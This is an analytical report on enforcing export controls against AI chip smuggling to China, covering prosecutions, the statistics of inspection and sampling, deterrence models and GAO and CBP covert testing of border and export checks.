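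The claims about Thailand in these cases come mainly from American charges. Prosecutors allege a route through a Thai company in the case that CRN reported, and a route that passed through Thailand in the Janford case below. AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* relays a Bloomberg report that identifies the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro indictment as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. Since 19 November 2026, high-end Nvidia and AMD chips have needed individual American licences to go to Thailand, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026). BIS runs that control, which gives it a say over sales into Thailand but does not place its officers in Thai warehouses.

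Hong Kong is the busiest of these stops. More than half of China's semiconductor imports, worth about $124 billion, passed through it in the first five months of 2026, according to Fong's *HK emerges as strategic hub for AI chip reexports* (2026), a newspaper column that welcomes the trade. Hong Kong customs does catch chip smugglers under its own rules. In July 2026 officers stopped a private car on its way to the mainland with about 225,000 chips in it, Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026) reports. They charged the driver and passenger with attempting to export unmanifested cargo, an offence that applies to goods of any type or origin and carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of HK$2 million. The load was worth about $790,000, or $3.50 a chip, so these were cheap components and not AI processors.

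Nvidia chips stored in Hong Kong are not suspicious in themselves. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 is an older model that Washington now allows Nvidia to sell to approved Chinese customers. People familiar with the matter said that small quantities had still moved through intermediaries and indirect routes. An officer who found H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse would need the licence papers to know whether they were there lawfully.

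### Two cases in the American courts

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people, all living in the United States, with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, controlled Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never did any real estate business and served as a front for buying the chips. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, Ho, Li and the fourth defendant, Jing Chen, found customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another American company.

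The indictment describes four exports. Two took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips, and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors say the defendants used false paperwork and fake contracts, lied about the destination, never applied for a licence, and received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. These are charges, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Even if the charges are true, two disrupted exports out of four can't be used to estimate the share of such shipments that agents catch, because all four come from a group they had already found.

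The case against Greg Lui, who owns a California computer company called EarthMade, is far larger. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) values the servers involved at more than $300 million. Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiracy to violate export control law, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The indictment alleges that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with documents naming permissible end users, and re-exported them to China, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026).

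In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Such a shipment did not then need an American licence, as NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports, so American authorities would have seen little of it. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China, according to the indictment. If the allegations are right, the re-export broke American law but no Malaysian AI chip rule, because Malaysia's permit requirement came later.

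Kovar reports from the indictment that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. These payments look odder than the freight, because shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and do not pay for the goods themselves. The BIS list of red flags is written for honest sellers, but here the seller was the accused, so his bank was better placed to notice the unusual payments.

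Hsu's guilty plea in the Texas case is evidence that goods can reach China through Singapore. The Janford and Lui indictments describe a similar pattern, but their allegations have not yet been proven.

### Comparing imports with data-centre capacity

Governments can look for diversion without tracking individual servers. AI servers need space and a lot of electricity, so analysts can estimate how much data centre capacity a country's imports would require and compare it with the capacity the country has. If a country imports many more servers than its data centres could house and power, some of them may be going elsewhere.

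OBON is the best-known example. Prosecutors put the buyer's orders at about $2.5 billion, which would buy roughly 9,000 servers at the price in Lui's order, about $280,000 each. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 9,000 would need around 90 megawatts before cooling. Newer models cost more and draw more power, which changes the figure but not its scale. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says officials put the requirement at 100 megawatts and believe Nvidia should have noticed that OBON did not have that much power. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running.

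An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that startups use servers as assets to raise money and secure data-centre space. Nvidia has a point that a young firm may well buy servers before it has a building for them. Limiting sales to established operators would also shut out honest newcomers. But a red flag only obliges a seller to ask questions, and asking where the buyer will find 100 megawatts of power is a modest request when the order runs to billions of dollars.

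Sales figures can also suggest a gap that does not exist. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's February 2025 filing, second only to the United States, yet only about 1% of Nvidia's chips were shipped to data centres there, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. The filing counted sales that companies booked through Singapore for delivery elsewhere, and much of this trade may have been lawful. Nvidia now classifies revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and the United States, Taiwan and China make up 98% of the total. This removes the misleading signal but makes the published figures nearly useless for identifying transit countries. Customs statistics record physical movements, but the product codes that countries share are too broad to separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

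Demand is just as hard to interpret. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg he had never got a clear answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia without serving customers in China. One explanation is that many of the chips serve Chinese customers without leaving the region. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Renting computing power was a known way around the chip rules, and Washington moved to restrict it in November 2026, but it is not diversion of hardware. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the demand comes from such leasing because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

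Smuggling can also be hard to detect in a country with many data centres. At $280,000 each, the $300 million of servers in the Lui case would be about 1,100 machines, drawing about 11 megawatts. Malaysia now has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, so if all of those servers went missing, the national comparison would change by less than 1%.

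## The chance of being caught when few shipments are checked

Smuggling on the scale that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro and Lui cases takes many shipments, so the risk to the whole operation is higher than the risk to any one box. If officers select a shipment with probability s and recognise the violation with probability r, it gets through with probability 1 − sr. If a smuggler sends n shipments, and the outcome of each is independent of the others, they all get through with probability (1 − sr)^n. The chance that officers catch at least one is therefore:

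1 − (1 − sr)^n

Suppose officers open 2% of boxes and always recognise smuggled goods. A smuggler who sends 50 boxes has a 64% chance of losing at least one. If officers recognise the goods only half the time, the chance falls to 40%. If they always recognise the goods but open only one box in 10,000, a smuggler who sends 100 boxes has about a 1% chance of losing any.

The 40% figure assumes independence, which often overstates the chance of being caught, because a false label that fools one officer will probably fool the next. Suppose that half of all smugglers use a disguise that no officer sees through, and the other half use one that every officer sees through. The average chance of recognition is still 50%, but the chance that a smuggler with 50 boxes loses at least one falls from 40% to 32%. That chance can never exceed 50%, however many boxes are shipped, whereas under independence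 it would eventually approach 100%.

The formula also doesn't measure how many goods get through. If each of 50 boxes has a 1% chance of being detected, officers stop half a box on average and the other 49.5 arrive. A catch hurts smugglers much more if it leads agents to the rest of the operation. In Operation Gatekeeper, chips were still moving through a New Jersey warehouse three months after agents stopped the Atlanta shipment.

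### Sampling from a register

Inspectors have far better odds when they start with a list of what should be there. Suppose a register lists every AI chip in a country, and 5% of the chips are missing. An official picks chips from the register at random and asks to see each one. The chance that the first 59 are all present is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so 59 checks will find at least one missing chip with 95% probability. If only 1% are missing, it takes 299 checks. In general, if m is the share missing and C is the probability of success the official wants, the number of checks is:

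n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − rm)

For 95%, this comes to roughly 3 divided by rm.

Plant health inspectors use the same method to look for pests in cargo. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard, includes the chance of recognition and advises inspectors not to assume that it is 100%. Its figures for large consignments, at 95% confidence, carry over directly to missing chips:

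| Share missing | Checks needed if inspectors always recognise the problem | Checks needed if they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Halving the chance of recognition doubles the work. If the chance is zero, no number of checks will help.

The number of checks needed to find a problem depends little on the size of the register. If 1% of items are bad, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 258 checks on a register of 1,000 items, 294 on one of 10,000 and 298 on one of 200,000. Checking a fixed percentage therefore protects small registers much less than large ones. If 10% of items are bad, a 2% sample of 100 items means two checks and a 19% chance of finding one, while a 2% sample of 3,000 items means 60 checks and a 99.8% chance. An agency that reports only its inspection rate leaves out the number of checks, which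 matters more.

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies this arithmetic to AI chips. It proposes that BIS keep a register of exported chips and check a random sample, either on site or by asking owners to send chips in at short notice. With a million chips on the register and 10,000 missing, 229 checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the missing chips. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. The number of checks does grow with the stock in this plan, because the number of missing chips it aims to detect stays at 10,000. In a stock of ten million, that is only 0.1%, and inspectors would need about ten times as many checks for the same chance of finding one.

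The plan would catch only large-scale smuggling. The same paper sets an ideal limit of tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year. If 1,000 of the million chips were missing, 229 checks would have about a 20% chance of detecting at least one. If 100 were missing, the chance would be about 2%.

One site visit can cover a whole data centre, because an inspector can count the servers and then examine a few closely. Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visit larger sites more often. That is 420 inspections in six months, whereas checking 420 single chips would cover only 0.04% of the million. Aarne and Grunewald estimate the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips. BIS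 currently makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods.

All of this assumes that the missing chips are on the register. Suppose a million chips exist, but owners have registered only 900,000, and smugglers have taken the other 100,000 to China. Inspectors could check 10,000 registered chips, find every one in its place, and correctly conclude that almost none of the registered chips are missing, even though a tenth of all the chips are in China. Avellar and Grunewald would like a register to cover re-exports from third countries as well as exports from the United States, but they doubt that every government would cooperate. Similarly, a port officer who samples from export declarations will never pick an undeclared shipment, so a random check has to sample from the boxes on the dock.

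### Random and targeted checks

Suppose 10,000 shipments leave a port, 100 of them contain smuggled goods, and officers have time to open 200. If they choose at random and always recognise smuggled goods, they will find two smuggled shipments on average. Suppose instead that software picks out 1,000 suspicious shipments, including 50 of the smuggled ones. If officers choose their 200 at random from this group, they will find ten on average, five times as many with the same number of inspections.

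But the other 50 smuggled shipments now cannot be discovered, and the officers cannot know whether there are 50 or 500. Smugglers also adapt, and if they work out what makes a shipment look suspicious, perhaps only five of the 100 will remain in the suspicious group. The officers will then find one on average, half as many as they would have found at random. To the agency, this would look like success, because seizures would have fallen by 90%. The plant health standard accepts targeted sampling when inspectors only want to find pests, but it warns that the results cannot be used to estimate anything about the whole consignment.

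Software that learns from past inspections can make this worse, because it gets feedback only on the shipments that officers opened. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, finds that always investigating the claims with the highest predicted fraud can stop a model from ever learning the true pattern. Choosing purely at random avoids this problem but finds little fraud when fraud is rare. The paper instead proposes choosing at random with the odds weighted by predicted fraud, so that an unsuspicious claim still has a small chance of selection. *Take a Chance* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea on customs data from three countries. Inspecting a mixture of likely frauds and uncertain cases eventually did better than inspecting only the likely frauds, because trade patterns changed and the old predictions became less accurate.

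Measuring what targeting misses takes many random checks. In the port example, the 9,000 unsuspicious shipments contain 50 smuggled ones, or about 0.56%. Officers would need 538 random checks in this group for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they made 20 of the 200 checks in each round random, they would lose only about one targeted find per round, but they would need 27 rounds to reach 538.

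Randomly examining 2,995 of the containers that the United States exports by sea would cost about $300,000, at CBP's estimate of $101 each. If one container in 1,000 broke the rules in a way that officers could recognise, this sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The same method would be impractical for AI chips alone. If only one container in a million held smuggled servers, officers would have to open more than 2.5 million containers for the same chance of finding one. Smuggled chips are a tiny part of total trade but could be a noticeable part of all AI chips, so random checks work much better on a register of chips than at a port.

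American customs officials have long known about random checks. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) describes programmes at both the customs and immigration services that compared violations found in random and targeted inspections. Inspectors did not always follow the sampling rules or search as thoroughly as required, so the statistics may have been unreliable. In 2006 GAO reported that CBP was still only planning to compare random inspections of sea containers with the results of its targeting system. In 2012 GAO recommended that CBP regularly assess how well its targeting rules worked. In September 2025 GAO found that CBP had not clearly defined "high-risk" for its inspection-rate measure. This work mostly concerned arrivals rather than exports.

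### When the smuggler chooses the route

The average chance of catching a violation can be much higher than the chance on the least-guarded route. Suppose half of all controlled goods leave by a route where officers would catch 10% of violations, and half by a route where they would catch 1%. The average is 5.5%, but a smuggler who can choose the second route faces a risk of 1%. Doubling the checks on the first route would raise the average to 10.5% but leave his risk at 1%. Moving checks from the first route to the second until both reached 5.5% would make his risk more than five times higher without any extra inspections.

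A route that is slow, expensive or unsuitable for fragile servers needs a lower inspection rate than others, because smugglers already have reasons to avoid it. Smugglers usually don't know the true rates, though they can learn something from the shipments they lose. But an agency that wants to deter smugglers who can choose their route should worry first about its lowest rate. For goods leaving the United States, that rate is probably close to zero, because many land crossings did no outbound inspections.

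Police at Los Angeles airport faced a similar problem because they could not watch every terminal at once. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes how researchers modelled this as a game in which the police choose where to patrol and an attacker chooses a terminal. The solution was a randomised schedule, weighted so that no terminal became an easy target. The airport began using a system based on this idea, called ARMOR, in 2007, and police seized noticeably more guns and drugs afterwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since seizures can rise for many reasons and attacks were too rare to measure.

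### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler gains G if a shipment gets through and loses L if officers catch it, and the detection probability is p. On average he makes (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, and smuggling stops paying, once:

p > G / (G + L)

With G = 50 and L = 150, the threshold is 50/200, or 25%. If the detection probability is only 1%, L has to exceed 99 times G, or 4,950.

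The risk of losing the goods is not enough to deter AI chip smugglers. *Diversion and resale* (2026), in which the AI research group Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling, notes that resale prices in China could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a server bought for $280,000 would bring a profit of $140,000 to $280,000 before expenses. If the smuggler risked only the server, officers would have to catch between a third and a half of all shipments to make the trade unprofitable.

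Penalties lower the threshold, the chance of being caught above which smuggling loses money on average. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million in total profit, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million. According to the paper, several documented cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. With an average profit of $47 million and a $200 million penalty, the threshold is about 19%. If the government collected only a quarter of the penalty, the threshold would rise to about 48%. CNAS also notes that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

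These calculations assume that smugglers care only about average profit. But many people fear prison more than a fine of any size, and whether they are deterred depends on how likely they think they are to be caught, which may be far from the real probability.

### Why higher fines may not reduce smuggling

Raising L lowers the threshold, but Tsebelis (1989) argued in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* that higher fines need not reduce offending. His example was drivers and traffic police, and the argument applies just as well to smugglers and customs officers.

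Suppose an inspection costs the officers 1, and catching a smuggler is worth 20 to them. If they always inspect, nobody smuggles, so inspections are a waste and the officers stop. Smuggling then becomes worthwhile again, and so does inspecting. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for officers to inspect and smugglers to smuggle unpredictably, each just often enough that the other side has no reason to change.

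The officers inspect 25% of the time, because at that rate, G/(G + L), the smuggler makes nothing on average whether he smuggles or not. The smuggler smuggles 5% of the time, because at that rate an inspection brings in 20 × 5% = 1 on average, exactly what it costs. If L triples to 450, the inspection rate at which smuggling breaks even falls to 50/500, or 10%. The smuggling rate stays at 5%, because it depends only on the officers' costs and rewards. The higher fine deters smuggling in the short run, but the officers then inspect less often, and smuggling returns to its old level.

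Tsebelis concluded that a government wanting fewer violations should change the enforcers' incentives. In the example, if an inspection cost half as much, the smuggling rate would fall to 2.5%. He also argued that the result holds under weaker assumptions, such as when the two sides are unsure of each other's payoffs, or when people do whatever worked best last time.

As evidence, he cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little data to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because poor data could also hide a real but modest effect. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objected to the theory on the grounds that the two sides meet repeatedly, so a single round is the wrong model, and Ordeshook criticised other parts of the argument. In some later models, which allow for chance in small populations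 or let the odds of detection depend on the players' behaviour, higher penalties can reduce offending.

The least realistic assumption for export controls is that officers can inspect as often as they like. If they have the staff to inspect only 5% of shipments and the threshold is 25%, smuggling is always profitable on average, however hard they work. If a higher penalty raised L to 1,450, the threshold would fall to 3.3%, which the officers could reach, and the smuggling rate would drop from 100% to 5%. Tsebelis's result describes an agency that has spare capacity and inspects less when smuggling falls. An agency that can inspect very few shipments has much more to gain from heavier penalties, provided that it can collect them.

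### Announcing the policy in advance

The officers in Tsebelis's model also cannot commit to an inspection rate. If they could announce that they would inspect 26% of shipments at random, and everyone believed them, smuggling would lose 2 on average with G = 50 and L = 150, so a smuggler who cared only about profit would stop. The officers would then be tempted to inspect less because they would no longer be finding anything, but violations would stay at zero if they kept to the announced rate. Tsebelis considered the case where the police choose a rate first and thought the equilibrium would be the same, because the police would want to relax once the public obeyed, but a binding commitment would prevent them from relaxing.

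Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Inspection games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes an inspector who becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections that can raise false alarms and concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the inspection procedures in advance will follow the rules. If higher fines raised L to 450, an announced rate of 11% would be enough to keep violations at zero, with fewer than half the inspections.

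The inspector should announce the inspection rate but keep the dates secret. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and an inspected party who can count them. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, the inspected party can break the rules without being caught. An agency with an annual quota of visits therefore has good reason not to reveal when it has used them up.

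Detection also depends on whether officers recognise a violation when they inspect a shipment. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises a version of the game by Avenhaus and his co-authors in which the inspector has one probability of missing a violation and another of raising a false alarm. If officers recognise only half the violations they inspect, an announced rate of 26% produces a detection probability of 13%, and smuggling still pays. To deter it, they would have to announce a rate of just over 50%. Stricter tests would miss fewer violations but would usually delay more lawful goods.

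A law that set a minimum inspection rate would be one way to hold an agency to such a promise, and some of the bills in Congress on southbound vehicles would do roughly that. The Senate bill with the 20% minimum applies it only "where practicable", which would let officers inspect less. A more basic problem is that CBP does not count its examinations of export cargo, so it could not prove that it had kept the promise.

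### What seizures leave out

If officers catch a share p of all smuggled shipments, the total number smuggled is the number of seizures divided by p. Twenty seizures mean about 200 smuggled shipments if p is 10% and about 2,000 if p is 1%, and the number of seizures alone is not enough to tell which is right.

Trends in seizures are no easier to interpret. Suppose seizures rise from 20 one year to 30 the next. If p, the chance of catching a smuggled shipment, was 2% in the first year, there were about 1,000 smuggled shipments that year. If p then rose to 5% because officers had better tips, smuggling fell to about 600 shipments. If p instead fell to 1% because smugglers got better at hiding, smuggling rose to about 3,000.

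CBP tries to estimate the total number of major violations among private vehicles entering the country by land. In a 2019 report, GAO described CBP's interception rate as the share of this projected total that officers catch. The rate is accurate only if the projection is, and the projection has to come from something other than ordinary seizures, such as random searches.

Nobody has a random sample from which to measure AI chip smuggling, so researchers have had to guess how much of it is detected. Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025 and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the computing power of Nvidia's H100. It then assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion had become public, with a median of 25% influenced by estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 300,000 by the ends of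 that range gives 375,000 and three million. Epoch's own estimate is lower, at 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of about 530,000, partly because it allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

Epoch made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one sells, which gave a median of about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave a final range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but the ranges are very wide, and the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. The 2025 CNAS report, which extrapolated from known cases, estimated the total for 2024 alone at 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

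Epoch's 25% chance of detection includes smuggling discovered afterwards, so it is not the chance that a customs officer stops a shipment. Investigators who catch a repeat offender often uncover earlier shipments that arrived long ago.

Two cases also account for most of Epoch's total of alleged diversion. About half comes from the Super Micro case, and most of the rest comes from Megaspeed, the cloud firm under investigation in Singapore. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have been smuggled. If none were, the known total would fall by more than a third, though the number of chips in China would not change.

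## Covert tests of borders and export controls

In a covert test, officials or researchers pose as smugglers or dishonest buyers, try to get a prohibited item or a false identity past a control, and count how often someone stops them. With enough attempts, the share stopped is an estimate of the detection probability for violations of that kind. Seizure figures can't provide this estimate because they leave out the violations officers miss.

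A covert test examines the people and machines that are supposed to stop smugglers, and it normally ends with a briefing instead of an arrest. It differs from a sting, such as the one in Operation Gatekeeper, where a BIS agent went undercover to collect evidence against suspected smugglers.

### How investigators set up a test

GAO formed a team for this work in 2005. Its leader, Kutz (2007), explained to Congress in *Investigative Operations* how the team prepares a test. The investigators write a plan that sets out what they will test, what legal issues it raises and each step they will take. The team's leaders and two of GAO's top managers must approve it. The investigators then invent people and companies and forge documents to support them. They use only equipment and information that any member of the public could get, so if they succeed, a criminal of moderate means could have done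 the same. GAO calls this a red-team test because the agency being tested gets no warning, as it would in a blue-team test.

A covert test must do no harm if the item gets through or is lost. Testers have used non-working copies and small radioactive sources, and in one case they bought real material and refused it on delivery. Backup investigators wait nearby to identify everyone involved if officers uncover the test. If the team finds an immediate threat to public safety, it stops and alerts the police. Afterwards, the team tells the agency it tested what happened and suggests remedies.

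Testers also have to decide what counts as being caught, and the choice can reverse the result. In a test that GAO reported in 2006, investigators drove radioactive material into the United States at one crossing on the Canadian border and one on the Mexican border. Radiation detectors sounded the alarm at both crossings, but officers accepted forged shipping papers and a forged licence and let the vehicles through. The control passed both times if an alarm counts as being caught, but failed both times if officers must stop the material. CBP uses the stricter definition in its own tests, requiring an officer to detect the source and intercept it according to agency procedures, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014).

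### The export test of 2008–2009

The test most relevant to export controls began in May 2008. A House subcommittee had asked GAO to test whether its investigators could buy sensitive goods in the United States under false identities and send them abroad undetected. The investigators asked agencies what foreign governments and terrorists were trying to get, and read past prosecutions. They set up a bogus company with a website and rented mailboxes, and placed orders with manufacturers and distributors.

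In June 2009, Kutz reported the results for 12 items. The investigators bought ten of them for about $14,300 in total, borrowed one, and got a written quote for another.

| Item | Why it is sensitive | How investigators got it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered spark gap | Can detonate a nuclear weapon | Bought for $735 |
| Oscilloscope | Some versions help in developing weapons of mass destruction | Price quote only, over $7,500 |
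| Accelerometer | Suits "smart" bombs and measurements of nuclear explosions | Bought for $2,766 |
| Ten line receivers | Similar parts turn up in improvised bombs | Bought for $248 |
| Inclinometer | Can be used in improvised bombs | Bought for $548 |
| Gyro chip | Steers guided missiles | Bought for $3,146 |
| Two power amplifiers | Suit military radar | Bought for $227 |
| Infrared flags | Identify American soldiers at night | Bought for $78 |
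| Tactical vest | Body armour of a type the Marines wore in Iraq | Bought for $2,417 |
| Night-vision monocular | In use by American troops | Bought for $3,600 |
| Two encrypted radios | In use by American special forces | Borrowed free of charge |
| F-16 engine computer | Monitors a fighter jet's engine | Bought used for $570 |

The law did not require the sellers to check a domestic buyer, but several did. The gyro chip's manufacturer trained its staff in export rules, hired consultants, and warned the buyer that exports were restricted, but then accepted a false end-use statement. The seller of the engine computer searched public records for the invented buyer and saw nothing suspicious. The vest's seller noticed that the billing and shipping addresses differed and phoned the credit card company to check that the card was valid. The night-vision distributor normally sold only to the military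 and police, but it signed up the bogus company as a dealer, and the radio distributor offered the investigator a job.

None of these checks established that the company was real. The sellers confirmed that the buyer could pay and would sign a form, which a smuggler could also do. The inclinometer's manufacturer later told GAO that he had seen none of the red flags on the BIS list, and GAO agreed.

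The 12 results do not give a success rate, because Kutz does not say how many sellers the investigators approached or whether any turned them away. The investigators also looked for goods that smugglers were known to want, and seven of the items had already come up in export prosecutions.

For the second half of the test, manufacturers supplied dummy versions of some items. The investigators put them in plain boxes with false shipping papers and sent them by commercial mail to a country that GAO did not name but described as a known transshipment point. Police there knew about the test and had instructions for checking that the seals were intact and that no American official had opened the boxes. All the boxes arrived unopened, and the police mailed them back.

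Export enforcement officials were not surprised, and those at the Commerce Department said they knew of real smugglers who used similar methods. Officials from several agencies said there was no practical way to consistently pick out an otherwise unsuspicious parcel. Kutz concluded that the time to stop a smuggler was at the sale, because officers were unlikely to detect the goods afterwards. Ensign reported in *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls* that the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, called the lack of rules on domestic sales "an enormous loophole in the law". Five days later, at a separate hearing, Senator Benjamin Cardin worried that export controls were already putting American technology firms at a disadvantage and could push them to move abroad.

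An intact seal shows only that nobody opened the box, so the test cannot distinguish a parcel that nobody examined from one that was X-rayed without raising suspicion. The test also did not assess the transit country's customs service, because the police there were helping. The number of boxes is unclear, since Kutz says that investigators exported "a number of" dummies but names only two, the gyro chip and the accelerometer.

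### CBP's tests of its own officers

CBP has its own covert testers, who began in 2006 by testing defences against nuclear smuggling after Congress ordered tests of radiation screening at seaports. A CBP official hides a radioactive test source in a vehicle, container or suitcase, and a colleague posing as a traveller or driver tries to bring it into the country. Other officials record what happens, interview the officers involved afterwards, and write a one-page summary within 24 hours.

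GAO found that CBP ran 144 of these tests between fiscal 2006 and 2013, at 86 of 655 airports, seaports, land crossings, checkpoints and overseas posts. The testers had a budget of $1 million for fiscal 2009 to 2013, excluding salaries, which also had to cover tests of other controls, such as the detection of forged documents. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that the money had paid for more than 1,100 covert and open tests, or about $900 each.

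Officials chose sites that were busy, where local managers had asked for a test, or where an earlier test needed a follow-up. About half the tests took place on the southwest border. Border Patrol checkpoints, which stand on roads 25 to 100 miles inside the country, received 31% of the tests but made up only 5% of the sites. The 324 airport sites got 20 tests in eight years. CBP's testers acknowledged that their results applied only to the places they had visited.

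CBP also tested only what its equipment was designed to catch and left out known weaknesses. A pass therefore showed that officers and machines were working as intended, but not whether they would stop a smuggler who knew what the machines could not detect.

*CBP Needs a Comprehensive Process for Conducting Covert Testing and Resolving Vulnerabilities* (2020), a report by the department's internal auditor, DHS OIG, examined a later period. Congress had by then passed a law requiring CBP to base its covert tests on risk. Nine of the ten test plans the auditors reviewed gave no risk-based reason for the choice of test or location. They mostly covered travel arrangements and local contacts.

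The audit contains some of the few public figures on how often CBP fails covert tests. At ports of entry in fiscal 2018, officers missed 19 of 46 tests, or 41%. At Border Patrol checkpoints between fiscal 2016 and 2018, agents missed 44 of 82, or 54%. The 46 port tests were not a random sample. If they had been, the true miss rate would probably lie between 27% and 56%. The records were also incomplete. In the summer of 2018, the testers carried out 119 smuggling tests at nine locations, but their database held only 25.

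The testers also left five of their ten tests of an airport biometric system out of their summary. It was fair to exclude three, because the system was out of order. In the other two, the system was working and the test ended in a miss. The testers said they had been collecting data rather than testing, although they had described both attempts as tests in advance. Managers of the biometric programme had asked them not to try this scenario because they thought the software would probably fail.

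The testers were poorly placed to resist such requests because they needed the consent of the offices they tested. After officers failed a series of agricultural tests, the managers responsible said they had other priorities, and the testers stopped. Senior officials told the auditors that they judged the testing team by how willing the tested offices were to cooperate with it.

CBP disputed part of the audit, saying that its tests were meant to discover unknown risks and inform its risk assessments, so the assessments could not come first. This argument has some merit, since an agency that looks only where it expects trouble will miss trouble elsewhere. But without a written reason for choosing a site, nobody can later tell whether testers were looking for unknown risks or just choosing places where they were welcome. CBP accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations and said it had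 carried out four systemwide series of tests in fiscal 2019.

### Radioactive materials and the unwatched border

GAO's longest series of purchase tests concerns radioactive materials. Hospitals and factories use these materials, but terrorists could scatter them with ordinary explosives in a dirty bomb. Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state regulator.

In 2007 GAO investigators obtained a genuine NRC licence for a fictitious company. Nobody from the NRC met them or visited the company's supposed premises. They then altered the licence, and two suppliers agreed to ship machines containing a dangerous amount of radioactive material. The investigators also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when it said it would inspect the site first.

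In a 2016 investigation, GAO set up three companies, obtained a licence for one of them, and again got suppliers to agree to sell. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a test in which investigators used forged licences to order and pay for radioactive material from two American vendors. They refused the packages on delivery, so the material stayed with the vendor or the carrier. GAO also planned to test whether CBP would verify the licence on imported material, but abandoned the test because of safety and security concerns, which make controls on more dangerous items harder to test realistically.

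GAO recommended that the NRC make vendors confirm these licences with the regulator. The NRC drafted a rule that would have addressed some of the recommendations, but its commissioners voted not to proceed. By June 2024 nearly all the work had stopped, and the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024).

GAO's team has also tested stretches of border that had no officers. *Border Security* (Kutz and Cooney, 2007) describes visits to four areas on the Canadian border and three on the Mexican border. In three of the Canadian areas, investigators carried a duffel bag representing radioactive material or other contraband into the United States, and nobody stopped them. They did not try to cross from Mexico because it was too dangerous.

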